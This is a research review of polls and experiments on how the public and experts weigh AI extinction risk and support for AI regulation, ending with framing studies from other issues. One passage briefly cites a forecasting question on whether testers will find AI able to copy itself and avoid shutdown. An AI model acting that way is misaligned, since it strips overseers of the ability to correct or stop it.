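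Support for the motion fell by a net 3 percentage points, which doesn't establish the claim in a Munk Debates (2023) news item that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. The fall could have come from 3% of people switching to the sceptics, or from 20% switching to them while 17% switched the other way. The organisers also haven't said how many people voted by email. If supporters of the motion were slightly less likely than opponents to do so, support could have fallen by 3 points without anyone changing their mind.

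The error could also run in the other direction. In a show of hands at the end, von Wendt counted almost a tie among the people visible behind the stage. Von Wendt, who strongly favours Bengio and Tegmark's side, thought the sceptics came across as quite convincing. One possible reason is that most listeners already knew the sceptics' points, such as that people have always feared new technology. Another is that Mitchell's outright dismissal made LeCun seem like the moderate choice.

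Engagious also played its focus groups a script that made an optimistic case for AI. Participants did not believe many of its claims about how AI would transform health, food production and the economy, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But the script was mostly about AI's benefits, and people can doubt those without thinking that AI is likely to cause extinction. Engagious was also looking for the best way to argue for safety rules, and opponents of such rules might write a more persuasive script.

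### People who have already heard both sides

Long exposure to opposing arguments does not always bring opinions together, even among people who know the arguments well. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, estimated the risks from various threats to humanity. The specialists gave higher estimates, especially for AI. The two groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion neither had materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

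Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence to support their existing beliefs, because nobody could check long-term forecasts for decades. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-term forecasts of AI risk would be.

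The writer Scott Alexander suggested, more charitably, that many participants might have been new to the arguments about AI, and had to fit them in among a dozen other questions. In April and May 2023 the institute ran a second project that gave people more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

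In this project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a nearly permanent collapse of civilisation. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. The arguments don't explain all of that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

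The gap stayed wide even though each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain it. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at almost all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed more about what would follow. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group thought that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out.

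The gap was much smaller when the question covered the next thousand years and also included a huge fall in population or well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was then 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Many sceptics also thought their own low estimates were worryingly high. One argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. This fits Karger's suggestion that people with very different estimates might still agree on some policies.

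The sceptics were more willing to change their minds over events than theory. One of the questions whose answer would most narrow the gap between the groups was whether independent testers would find, by 2030, that an AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. This fits the Engagious focus groups, where an account of a real incident persuaded people who had not been swayed by company heads' warnings. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, averaged over the possible answers. To show the usual size of a change in view, they give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and would raise it to about 3.4% if a worrying development took place, or lower it to about 0.4% if it didn't.

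These results show how stable opinions are among people who hold them firmly. The institute chose participants for the second project because they disagreed strongly, and most of the public has never spent 30 hours thinking about AI. The Harvard results suggest that people who know less are easier to persuade, presumably toward reassurance as well as alarm.

### AI experts who accept the objections

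Many AI experts agree with the objections that the public raises. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academic AI researchers. He asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
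| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

These percentages aren't comparable with those from Rethink Priorities, because it is easier to agree with a statement than to think of it yourself. But they show that people can accept an objection without dismissing the problem. Since 43% and 77% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the experts must have thought both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

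Experts who knew more about AI safety research were less likely to accept the objections. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the other experts. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. The sample also included some safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks as part of their job.

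Field also randomly assigned the experts to read one of four short texts: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why advanced AI may be hard to control, an older essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of technology, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

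Some experts who read the warnings came up with their own rebuttals. One complained that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, and another that it offered dramatic storytelling but no evidence. Well-informed readers can therefore think of counterarguments even when a warning includes none. Most of the public knows less about AI, so whether they hear objections from somebody else may matter more.

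### Chatbots, and the experiment that is missing

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have randomly assigned members of the public to receive a warning about AI catastrophe with or without a rebuttal, either in print or from a chatbot. Hoes and Gilardi came closest in some respects, because some of their participants read headlines about AI's benefits, but no participant read both those and the warnings.

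Chatbots can change opinions on related subjects. *DeliberationBench* (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans and had some of them discuss political questions or generative AI policy with a language model, for about ten minutes on average. On the AI questions, 44% of those people said the conversation had changed their views, and their answers moved by an average of 1.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale. That average counts moves in both directions, so it doesn't show whether people came to favour stricter or looser policies. The researchers found that discussing the issue caused the changes, and that just thinking about it or just chatting with a language model did not.

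*Just the Facts* (2026) examined why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. A chatbot that gave relevant facts and counterarguments without being instructed to persuade reduced belief by about 12 points. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect. Only the version that had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments did clearly worse.

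It's unclear how far this applies to AI catastrophe. A chatbot can check a conspiracy theory's claims about the past against records, but no such records exist for predictions about advanced AI, so a sceptical chatbot would have to rely more on analogies and on doubts about each step of the argument. The concerned experts in the second forecasting project spent eight weeks in discussion with sceptics who had such doubts, and the concerned experts' median estimate fell by only a fifth. Facts might be more useful for correcting particular misunderstandings, such as the belief that an AI can do only what someone has programmed it to do, but correcting that belief would tend to increase alarm.

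A worried person who asks a chatbot about the risk may not get much reassurance. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 models' estimates of how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. The more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. If people treat a figure of about 10% as expert opinion, it might lower the estimates of an audience like the one at Harvard and raise those of someone who had thought the risk close to zero.

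## Whether support for AI rules survives arguments about cost, China and innovation

People who oppose AI rules can accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and still argue that the rules would do too much harm. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises this argument, collects examples from the industry's submissions and policy statements. OpenAI warned that AI development would move to countries with little oversight, and that even modest requirements could "undermine our national security". Google complained that policymakers often ignored the harm that misguided regulation could do to innovation.

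Several pollsters have tested this kind of argument by mentioning a cost in the question itself.

### Questions that mention a cost

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". 86% supported this and 9% opposed it. On another question, which mentioned no drawbacks, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. The two questions also differed in other ways, so the five-point difference doesn't measure the effect of mentioning a slowdown. To measure that effect, Quinnipiac would have to leave the clause out for a random half of respondents.

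Most people also favor safety when they have to choose between it and innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll in which 80% of registered voters said that AI regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, and 19% said the reverse. Even among Republicans, 77% put protection first. A forced choice can make a mild preference look strong, but people rank the goals similarly when they rate each one separately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

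However, the same survey found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. Because a slowdown is a benefit to them, the phrase "even if it slows down AI development" may have raised support for safety standards instead of lowering it. A harder test would mention something most people would hate to lose, such as jobs in their own state.

Support also depends on what other options people are offered. When Quinnipiac offered four answers about the pace of development, 30% of people said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted companies to slow down. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people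 must have supported both. Most Americans seem willing to accept a halt, but fewer than a third prefer it when they can choose something milder. Opponents of a strict bill could exploit this by proposing a weaker one.

### The argument that China will win

Many Americans care about falling behind China. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it important, by 54% to 34%. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* adds that people who were more familiar with AI applications considered American leadership more important. The argument about China might therefore persuade more people as AI use grows, although enthusiasm for the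 technology could explain both the familiarity and the wish to lead.

When pollsters ask voters to choose between regulating AI and staying ahead of China, most choose regulation. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if those rules might cede the lead in AI to China, and more Republicans took this side than the other. The same firm found much the same in March 2025. Most voters in that earlier survey also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow down China's AI development, but they gave this lower priority than regulation. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a wider margin in a December 2025 Fox News poll, in which 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development to manage risks and 2 in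 10 favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

These questions make the China argument weaker than it usually is in public debate by presenting safety and the race with China as alternatives. Someone who opposes regulation for OpenAI's reason would reject that choice because they think losing the race would itself threaten safety. None of these polls measures how many people would still choose strict rules after hearing that Chinese AI without such rules would be more dangerous.

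The pro-industry argument also does better when people judge it alone. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports an Institute for Family Studies survey that showed Americans several quotations without naming the speakers. One came from David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, who said that the country must do everything it can "to help our companies win" and remove a lot of red tape. Thirty-five percent of voters agreed, 21% disagreed and 44% did neither. By comparison, 60% agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV that AI developers must cultivate moral discernment. The institute was not a neutral sponsor, since it has publicly opposed attempts to block state AI laws, but its results suggest that many people have no firm response to the case for deregulation.

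Supporters of AI rules could answer the China argument by proposing rules that bind both countries. In the Engagious focus groups, some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, however, only 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 49% wanted it to act independently, as did six in ten Republicans. A treaty might therefore satisfy some people who worry about China but reduce support for the proposal among others.

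As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to hear that safety rules would give China the lead in AI. The closest is a study by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, published in 2019 and described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All participants read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the US and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles: a call for heavy investment to stay ahead of China, a warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or the same warning with an appeal to common humanity.

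Only the second article clearly changed opinions. It reduced support for more US investment in military AI by 27%. The article about staying ahead of China did little, perhaps because the control group had also just read about an arms race and could think of that argument themselves. The study asked about military spending and cooperation with China, not safety rules for companies. Many participants saw no conflict between the two policies. Among those who wanted to cooperate with China, 29% also wanted to invest more in military AI.

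### Wording and the proposed pause

In spring 2023, technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause on some kinds of AI research. YouGov asked Americans about the idea in three ways and found 58–61% in favour and 19–23% against. That April, Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 people using a more neutral question. It told them that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas YouGov had specified more than 1,000 in one of its versions, and it briefly gave the opposing view of other technology leaders. In this poll, 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% were unsure.

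The counterargument may not explain the gap of up to 10 points in support for the pause. One of YouGov's three versions also included a short statement of opposition, and it still found 60% in favour and 21% against. The lower figure could instead reflect the omission of the number of signatories, the objection coming from technology leaders, or differences between the samples.

Polls can differ by 15 points or more even when their questions are almost the same. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and found 55% in favour and 41% against. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and found 70% in favour and 21% against. A gap of a few points between two pollsters' results is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a counterargument.

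### Three polls on one Californian bill

Wording made a much larger difference in 2024, when California's legislature debated Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on developers of large AI models. The governor later vetoed the bill. A survey published in July by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates oversight of AI, found that 59% of Californians supported it (*SB 1047 Survey*, 2024). In August, a poll for the Chamber of Commerce found 28% support, according to a memo by Rosenblatt, a partner at the polling firm Bold Decision (*California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, 2024).

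In September the institute wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI. Support for SB1047 was 62%, according to the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Here is what respondents to each poll read before they answered.

| | Supporters' poll, July | Chamber's poll, August | Joint poll, September |
|---|---|---|---|
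| What the bill would do | Require safety tests; make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they did not take precautions | Create a state agency to determine how companies can develop AI; potentially fine small startups tens of millions of dollars if they ignore "state bureaucrats" | Require safety protocols, audits and certification; create a state board; let the attorney general sue |
| Case for | Future AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | Future AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
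| Case against | Harms innovation; creates red tape; drives companies away; hits small and open-source developers hardest | Drives companies, investment and jobs away | Concentrates power in the industry; harms open-source AI |
| Side heard last | Opponents | Opponents | Supporters |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |

The Chamber's poll left out what the bill was meant to prevent. Just before the question, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, wrote in response that the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring", according to The American Prospect. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill was surprised that such a slanted question produced only 46% opposition.

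The Chamber's figure is a poor estimate of what Californians thought about the actual bill, but it gives a rough idea of how voters might respond if they heard only the opponents' description. With that description, 28% still backed the proposal, about half the share in the other two polls. The Chamber's poll also offered a "neutral" answer and included only likely voters, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

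The supporters' poll is better evidence that the bill could withstand arguments about cost. Its respondents read the case for the bill and then the claim that it would harm innovation and drive companies out of California, and supporters still outnumbered opponents by almost three to one. The joint poll was a weaker test, even though both sides had helped to write it, because its main question left out the warning that companies would leave and put the supporters' case last.

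The joint poll asked the same people two more questions. After reading more arguments, 54% agreed more with the bill's supporters and 28% with its opponents. After reading a list of prominent people and groups on each side, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents. The supporters' lead fell from 37 points on the first question to 26 and then to 15.

Democrats accounted for much of this fall. Between the first question and the last, the share on the bill's side dropped from 68% to 50% among Democrats, but only from 53% to 47% among Republicans. The named critics included two well-known Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, and the named supporters included Elon Musk. Some respondents may have followed a party cue, which is information about where a party or politician stands. The evidence for this is only suggestive because the last question also added arguments about startups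 and innovation, and asked which side people agreed with instead of whether they supported the bill.

The July poll also asked about separate parts of the bill. Safety measures for advanced models had 74% support, and an emergency shutdown requirement had 73%. Only 53% supported a new state division to oversee compliance. Among Republicans, support was 70% for emergency shutdown and 36% for the new division. The Chamber's question therefore started with one of the least popular parts of the bill. Conservatives in the Engagious focus groups similarly mistrusted bureaucracy and were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation". Some liberals supported the measures but doubted that the government would enforce them competently. Opponents can thus reduce support for a safety law by drawing attention to the officials who would run it, without arguing against safety.

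People who supported SB 1047 would not necessarily base their vote on it. In the July poll, 47% of respondents said their representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote, 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that representative, and 16% said less likely.

### Experiments that vary the argument

The survey experiment in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of an argument than polls from different firms can. The researchers randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI can save energy, to read that it consumes a great deal, or to read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment and their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, both on scales from −100 to 100.

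| Message | Change in expected environmental effect | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.5 | −4.2 |
| AI consumes energy | −29.4 | +5.4 |

Beliefs about AI moved about five times as far as support for regulation did. The paper's abstract says that favourable messages lowered support for regulation, but the fall was not statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.069), even with a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction. The rise after the unfavourable message was significant on the same test (p = 0.027). If the fall was real, average support dropped from about 42 to about 37, still well above the neutral point of zero.

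The favourable message had a much larger effect on support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling, which rose by 15.4 points, probably because the message was about saving energy in buildings. The message gave people a reason to like AI but no direct reason to oppose regulation. An argument that regulation would raise energy bills might have had a larger effect on support for rules.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* tested what people want AI rules to achieve. In December 2025, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which proposal in each pair they preferred. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". They also varied in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national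 or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It was modest in India and too small to be statistically significant in China.

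The 12-point gap understates how often people chose safety over innovation when the two were paired. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. The whole gap must come from the other 57%, where it was about 21 points (12 divided by 0.57), or roughly 60% for safety to 40% for innovation.

That is a clear preference for safety, but a much narrower one than the 80% to 19% in the Fox News poll. Some of the difference comes from including countries such as India and China. Participants also had to consider the other two features. The main analysis included people who had failed an attention check, and their careless answers would bring the result closer to 50–50. Even so, the preference may be less one-sided than direct questions suggest.

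Participants also rated each proposal separately, and on average they supported even those meant to promote innovation. Many people apparently favor regulating AI whatever the regulation is for, so their support for "regulation" in a poll may not show whether they want the kind that would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### Support that does not depend on fear of catastrophe

The 2023 Rethink Priorities poll suggests that many people want AI rules without expecting AI to cause extinction. 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, but 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Even if everyone in that 22% wanted the agency, 48% of the public wanted it without thinking extinction that likely.

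The Engagious focus groups point the same way. These are the six policies that participants backed regardless of their views on catastrophe:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States would impose stronger export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
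- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

Engagious gives no percentages and does not name who commissioned the research. It also tested a script meant to build support for safety rules, so the participants were not giving unprompted opinions. Some of the policies also have an obvious appeal unrelated to catastrophe. For example, a person might want more say over data centres because of their electricity bill.

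Other worries could explain much of the support for rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulation across its seven countries, so distrust may matter more in some places than others.

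In both studies, people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of regulation. Alarm therefore seems to matter, but the studies measured perceived risk in general, and someone might rate AI as risky because of fraud or job losses. If a rebuttal only lowered the probability these people gave for an AI catastrophe, they might support rules almost as much as before. For the same reason, steady support for regulation is not evidence that people still believe in catastrophe.

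Broad support of this kind may also be hard to direct towards catastrophic risks. A voter who wants AI rules mainly to protect children might be satisfied by a law on chatbots for teenagers and lose interest in whether the most powerful models are tested.

Support for a pause may depend more on fear of catastrophe than support for ordinary regulation does. In the Rethink Priorities poll, people who thought extinction within 50 years was more likely supported a pause more strongly, even after the researchers accounted for age, political party and other characteristics. The link between expecting extinction and wanting a federal agency was weaker and less reliable. Similarly, in Johanna's experiment, the most frightening article increased support for a six-month pause more than the others did, but it had no such advantage for a federal agency. If this pattern holds, arguments that an AI catastrophe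 is unlikely would weaken support for a pause more than support for an agency, which is more vulnerable to complaints about bureaucracy and cost.

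## How competing messages cancel, and when the later one wins

The small studies of AI leave open what happens when a warning and a rebuttal compete for the same audience. Political scientists have studied this for much longer on other issues, including urban growth, civil liberties and climate change. They usually call the messages frames. A frame emphasises one consideration in an issue over others. For example, one frame for a plan to limit building at the edge of a city might emphasise saving countryside, while another might emphasise the price of houses.

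### Strong and weak messages heard together

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested combinations of frames on college students and other adults. One of their two experiments concerned a proposal to control urban growth. A separate group first rated protecting open space as a strong argument for the proposal and economic cost as a strong argument against it. The weaker frames were that the proposal would build a sense of community and, against it, that voters weren't competent to decide such a complicated question. Participants then saw different combinations of these frames, sometimes with one repeated, and a control group saw none.

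When people saw two strong frames on opposite sides, the frames largely cancelled out. A strong frame beat a weak one, even when people saw the weak one repeatedly. Some weak frames backfired when a strong one opposed them, perhaps because the comparison made them look flimsy. The second experiment tested opposing free speech and public safety frames on whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. On both issues, the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it.

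Part of this result is close to circular, since Chong and Druckman called a frame strong if people had already rated it effective. The finding about repetition is more informative. It suggests that a campaign can't make up for a poor argument just by spending more, at least among people who also hear a good argument from the other side.

Individuals may change their minds even if the average opinion ends up where it started. *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (Sniderman and Theriault, 2004) found that people who heard opposing frames tended to choose the side that fitted their existing principles, while a one-sided frame was more likely to pull them away from those principles. Hearing both sides could therefore leave the average unchanged while making people's opinions more consistent with their values, and perhaps further apart.

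Amsalem and Zoizner (2022), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 framing experiments on political subjects. Frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes but negligible effects on behaviour.

### When the messages arrive weeks apart

Outside a laboratory, people seldom hear both sides within a few minutes. As Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) point out, political debates take place over time, but most framing researchers had measured opinion at only one moment. Chong and Druckman addressed this in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) with two experiments, one on the Patriot Act, the American law that expanded surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001, and one on urban growth.

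Participants answered questions more than once. Some saw opposing messages together, while others saw one side first and the other days or weeks later. In the Patriot Act experiment, the supportive message was about fighting terrorism and the critical one about civil liberties.

Messages that people saw together cancelled each other out, as they had in 2007. When there was a gap between the messages, most people ended up closer to the more recent one, whichever side it favoured. The first message had worn off by the time they saw the second, so they put up little resistance to it. Two groups can therefore hear the same arguments and reach different opinions because of the timing.

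People who evaluated the first message carefully when they saw it were an exception. They tended to keep the opinion it gave them, and the later message moved them much less. Chong and Druckman produced this difference deliberately in the Patriot Act experiment. They asked some participants to rate how much each statement increased or decreased their support for the law, which made them form an opinion as they read, and asked others to rate how "dynamic" the language was, which drew their attention to the wording. The second group was more easily swayed by whichever message came last.

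In the urban growth experiment, Chong and Druckman compared people by their "need to evaluate", a personality measure of how readily someone forms opinions. People who scored high behaved more like those who had judged the Patriot Act statements as they read them.

### Two ways to form an opinion

Psychologists explain the difference by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. In a running judgement, also called online processing, people update an overall opinion each time they receive information, and they can keep the opinion after forgetting the information. In a memory-based judgement, they form no opinion until someone asks for one, then put it together from whatever they can remember. Zaller's account of survey answers describes memory-based judgement.

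*The Responsive Voter* (Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau, 1995) showed that judgements people update as they take in information can outlast their memory of the reasons. People who read about two candidates soon forgot most of what they had read, but their preferences still reflected it. If a pollster had asked them to explain, they might have given poor reasons for a well-founded opinion. Similarly, a worried person who can't explain how AI would cause a catastrophe may not have invented the worry on the spot.

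An invented example shows how much the type of judgement can matter. Suppose a fresh warning raises someone's stated probability of AI catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and a fresh rebuttal lowers it by the same amount. Suppose also that, for people who rely on memory, each message loses half its effect every week.

| How the person judges | What they hear | Change in stated probability just after the last message |
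|---|---|---|
| From memory | Both messages together | 0 |
| From memory | Warning, then rebuttal two weeks later | 2.5 − 10 = −7.5 |
| From memory | Rebuttal, then warning two weeks later | −2.5 + 10 = +7.5 |
| Running judgement | Warning, then rebuttal two weeks later | 10 − 5 = +5 |

The person in the last row has kept the full 10-point rise and gives the rebuttal only half its normal weight because they have already made up their mind. They finish more worried than they began, while someone who relied on memory and heard the same messages in the same order finishes less worried. But the latest message's effect fades quickly, and after another two weeks the 7.5-point fall in the second row would have shrunk to less than 2 points.

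### Delay before the question

The time between the last message and the question also matters. Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed this in *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion* (1959), using the two sides' cases from a trial over damages. They varied whether a week passed between the two cases and whether another week passed before participants gave their opinions.

| Time between the two cases | Time before giving an opinion | Which case had the advantage |
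|---|---|---|
| None | None | Neither |
| None | One week | The first |
| One week | None | The second |
| One week | One week | Neither |

Miller and Campbell found that the second case did best when people heard it some time after the first and answered while it was still fresh. The first case did best when people heard both in a row and answered a week later. Miller and Campbell attributed this to a small, lasting advantage for the first message, which the second can hide while it is fresh.

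In most survey experiments, as in the first row of this table, people read everything in one sitting and answer immediately. This may make two messages look evenly matched when one would have had the advantage a week later.

### When people choose what to read

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what people would read. Druckman and colleagues let some participants choose what to read in an experiment on health care policy that ran over several sessions. After seeing an initial frame, these participants tended to look for the same frame again, and they rejected later frames from the other side. Their opinions were about as stable as those of people assigned to see the first frame repeatedly.

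This reverses the usual advantage of the later message and helps explain why opinions can look changeable in experiments but steady in national polls. That stability may have little to do with the quality of the first argument, since people who read only one side never test their opinions against the best objections. If this applies to AI, people who first hear a warning and then follow writers who share that concern could stay worried for years, just as people who first hear that the danger is hype could stay unworried.

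### Denial messages about climate change

Climate change is the closest parallel to AI among the issues studied this way, because organised opponents dispute both the danger and the remedies. *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (McCright, Charters and colleagues, 2016) tested the effect of showing readers a denial message alongside a case for action.

The researchers recruited 1,591 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and randomly assigned each to read one of ten invented news articles. Some articles presented action on climate change as an economic opportunity, a matter of national security, a Christian duty or a way to protect public health, and others used none of these frames. Five of the articles also included a message denying that humans are changing the climate.

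The four favourable frames had little or no effect on people's beliefs about climate change. The denial message reduced belief that human-caused climate change is real, trust that climate science is true, and awareness of the consequences. It also reduced support for aggressive near-term cuts to American emissions.

A university news release, *Climate-change foes winning public opinion war* (2015), concluded that climate-change deniers were changing the minds of "Republicans and Democrats alike". McCright and colleagues emphasise that the effect was larger among conservatives than among moderates and liberals. Their experiment also measured opinion immediately after a single article, so it cannot show who is winning a decades-long public debate.

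The comparison somewhat favoured the denial message. The favourable frames gave reasons to act on climate change, whereas the denial message disputed the facts, so it is unsurprising that an article about economic opportunity didn't convince people that the planet was warming. Participants had also probably heard the case for action many times before, and they were more liberal than the general public, so fewer of them could become much more supportive. The design also made an effect of denial easier to detect. With ten groups of equal size, about 800 people would have read the denial message and 800 would not, but only about 320 would have read each favourable frame. The margin of error for the effect of a single frame would have been roughly 1.6 times as wide as for the effect of denial.

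Other experiments also suggest that favourable messages can fail. McCright and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Aklin and Urpelainen in which opposing frames undermined the case for clean energy. They also discuss an experiment by Lockwood in which people were less supportive of expanding renewable energy when it was presented as an economic opportunity than when it was presented as a response to climate change. People apparently doubted the promised jobs because they expected most of them to go abroad, even though nobody had given them that counterargument.

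Nisbet and colleagues (2013), in *Attitude Change in Competitive Framing Environments?*, also found that people's responses to competing climate frames depended on how open-minded they were. Zhou (2016) argues that climate frames rarely persuade because opinion is already so polarised by party, with gaps of around 40 percentage points. In one experiment that McCright and colleagues review, describing victims of climate change as distant and unlike the reader raised support for action among Democrats but lowered it among Republicans.

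### Whether it helps to answer back

None of the articles in McCright's experiment included a reply to the denial message. Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch tested replies in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (2019), which reports six experiments with a total of 1,773 people. Most were about vaccination, but the research also covered climate change. Participants followed a discussion in which someone denied the scientific evidence, then heard either no reply or a response from an advocate for science.

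The advocate could correct the facts, which Schmid and Betsch call a topic rebuttal, or expose a misleading method of argument, which they call a technique rebuttal. One such method is demanding that a vaccine be perfectly safe when no medical treatment is. Either kind of reply reduced the damage the denier did, and leaving the denier unanswered had the worst effect. Using both kinds together worked no better than using one. Replies did not backfire, even among American conservatives, who might have been expected to resist them. But people who heard both the denier and a reply were still somewhat less favourable to the science than they had been before.

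Older research on messages that raise objections to their own claims reaches a compatible conclusion. Daniel O'Keefe's *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999) pooled experiments that compared one-sided messages with messages that mentioned objections. Those that refuted the objections were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, and those that left them unrefuted were slightly less persuasive.

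This makes it more plausible that replies explain some of the difference between the AI Impacts poll and the Harvard survey. But O'Keefe's review found small effects, whereas the counterarguments in the AI Impacts poll appeared to have a large one. If that large effect is real, something other than the missing replies probably contributed to it.

### What conversation does

People also hear counterarguments from friends and colleagues. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, examined how conversation changes the influence of a news article. Their participants read an article about campaign finance reform. One version emphasised free speech, a reason to oppose limits on political money, and the other emphasised the power of special interests, a reason to support those limits.

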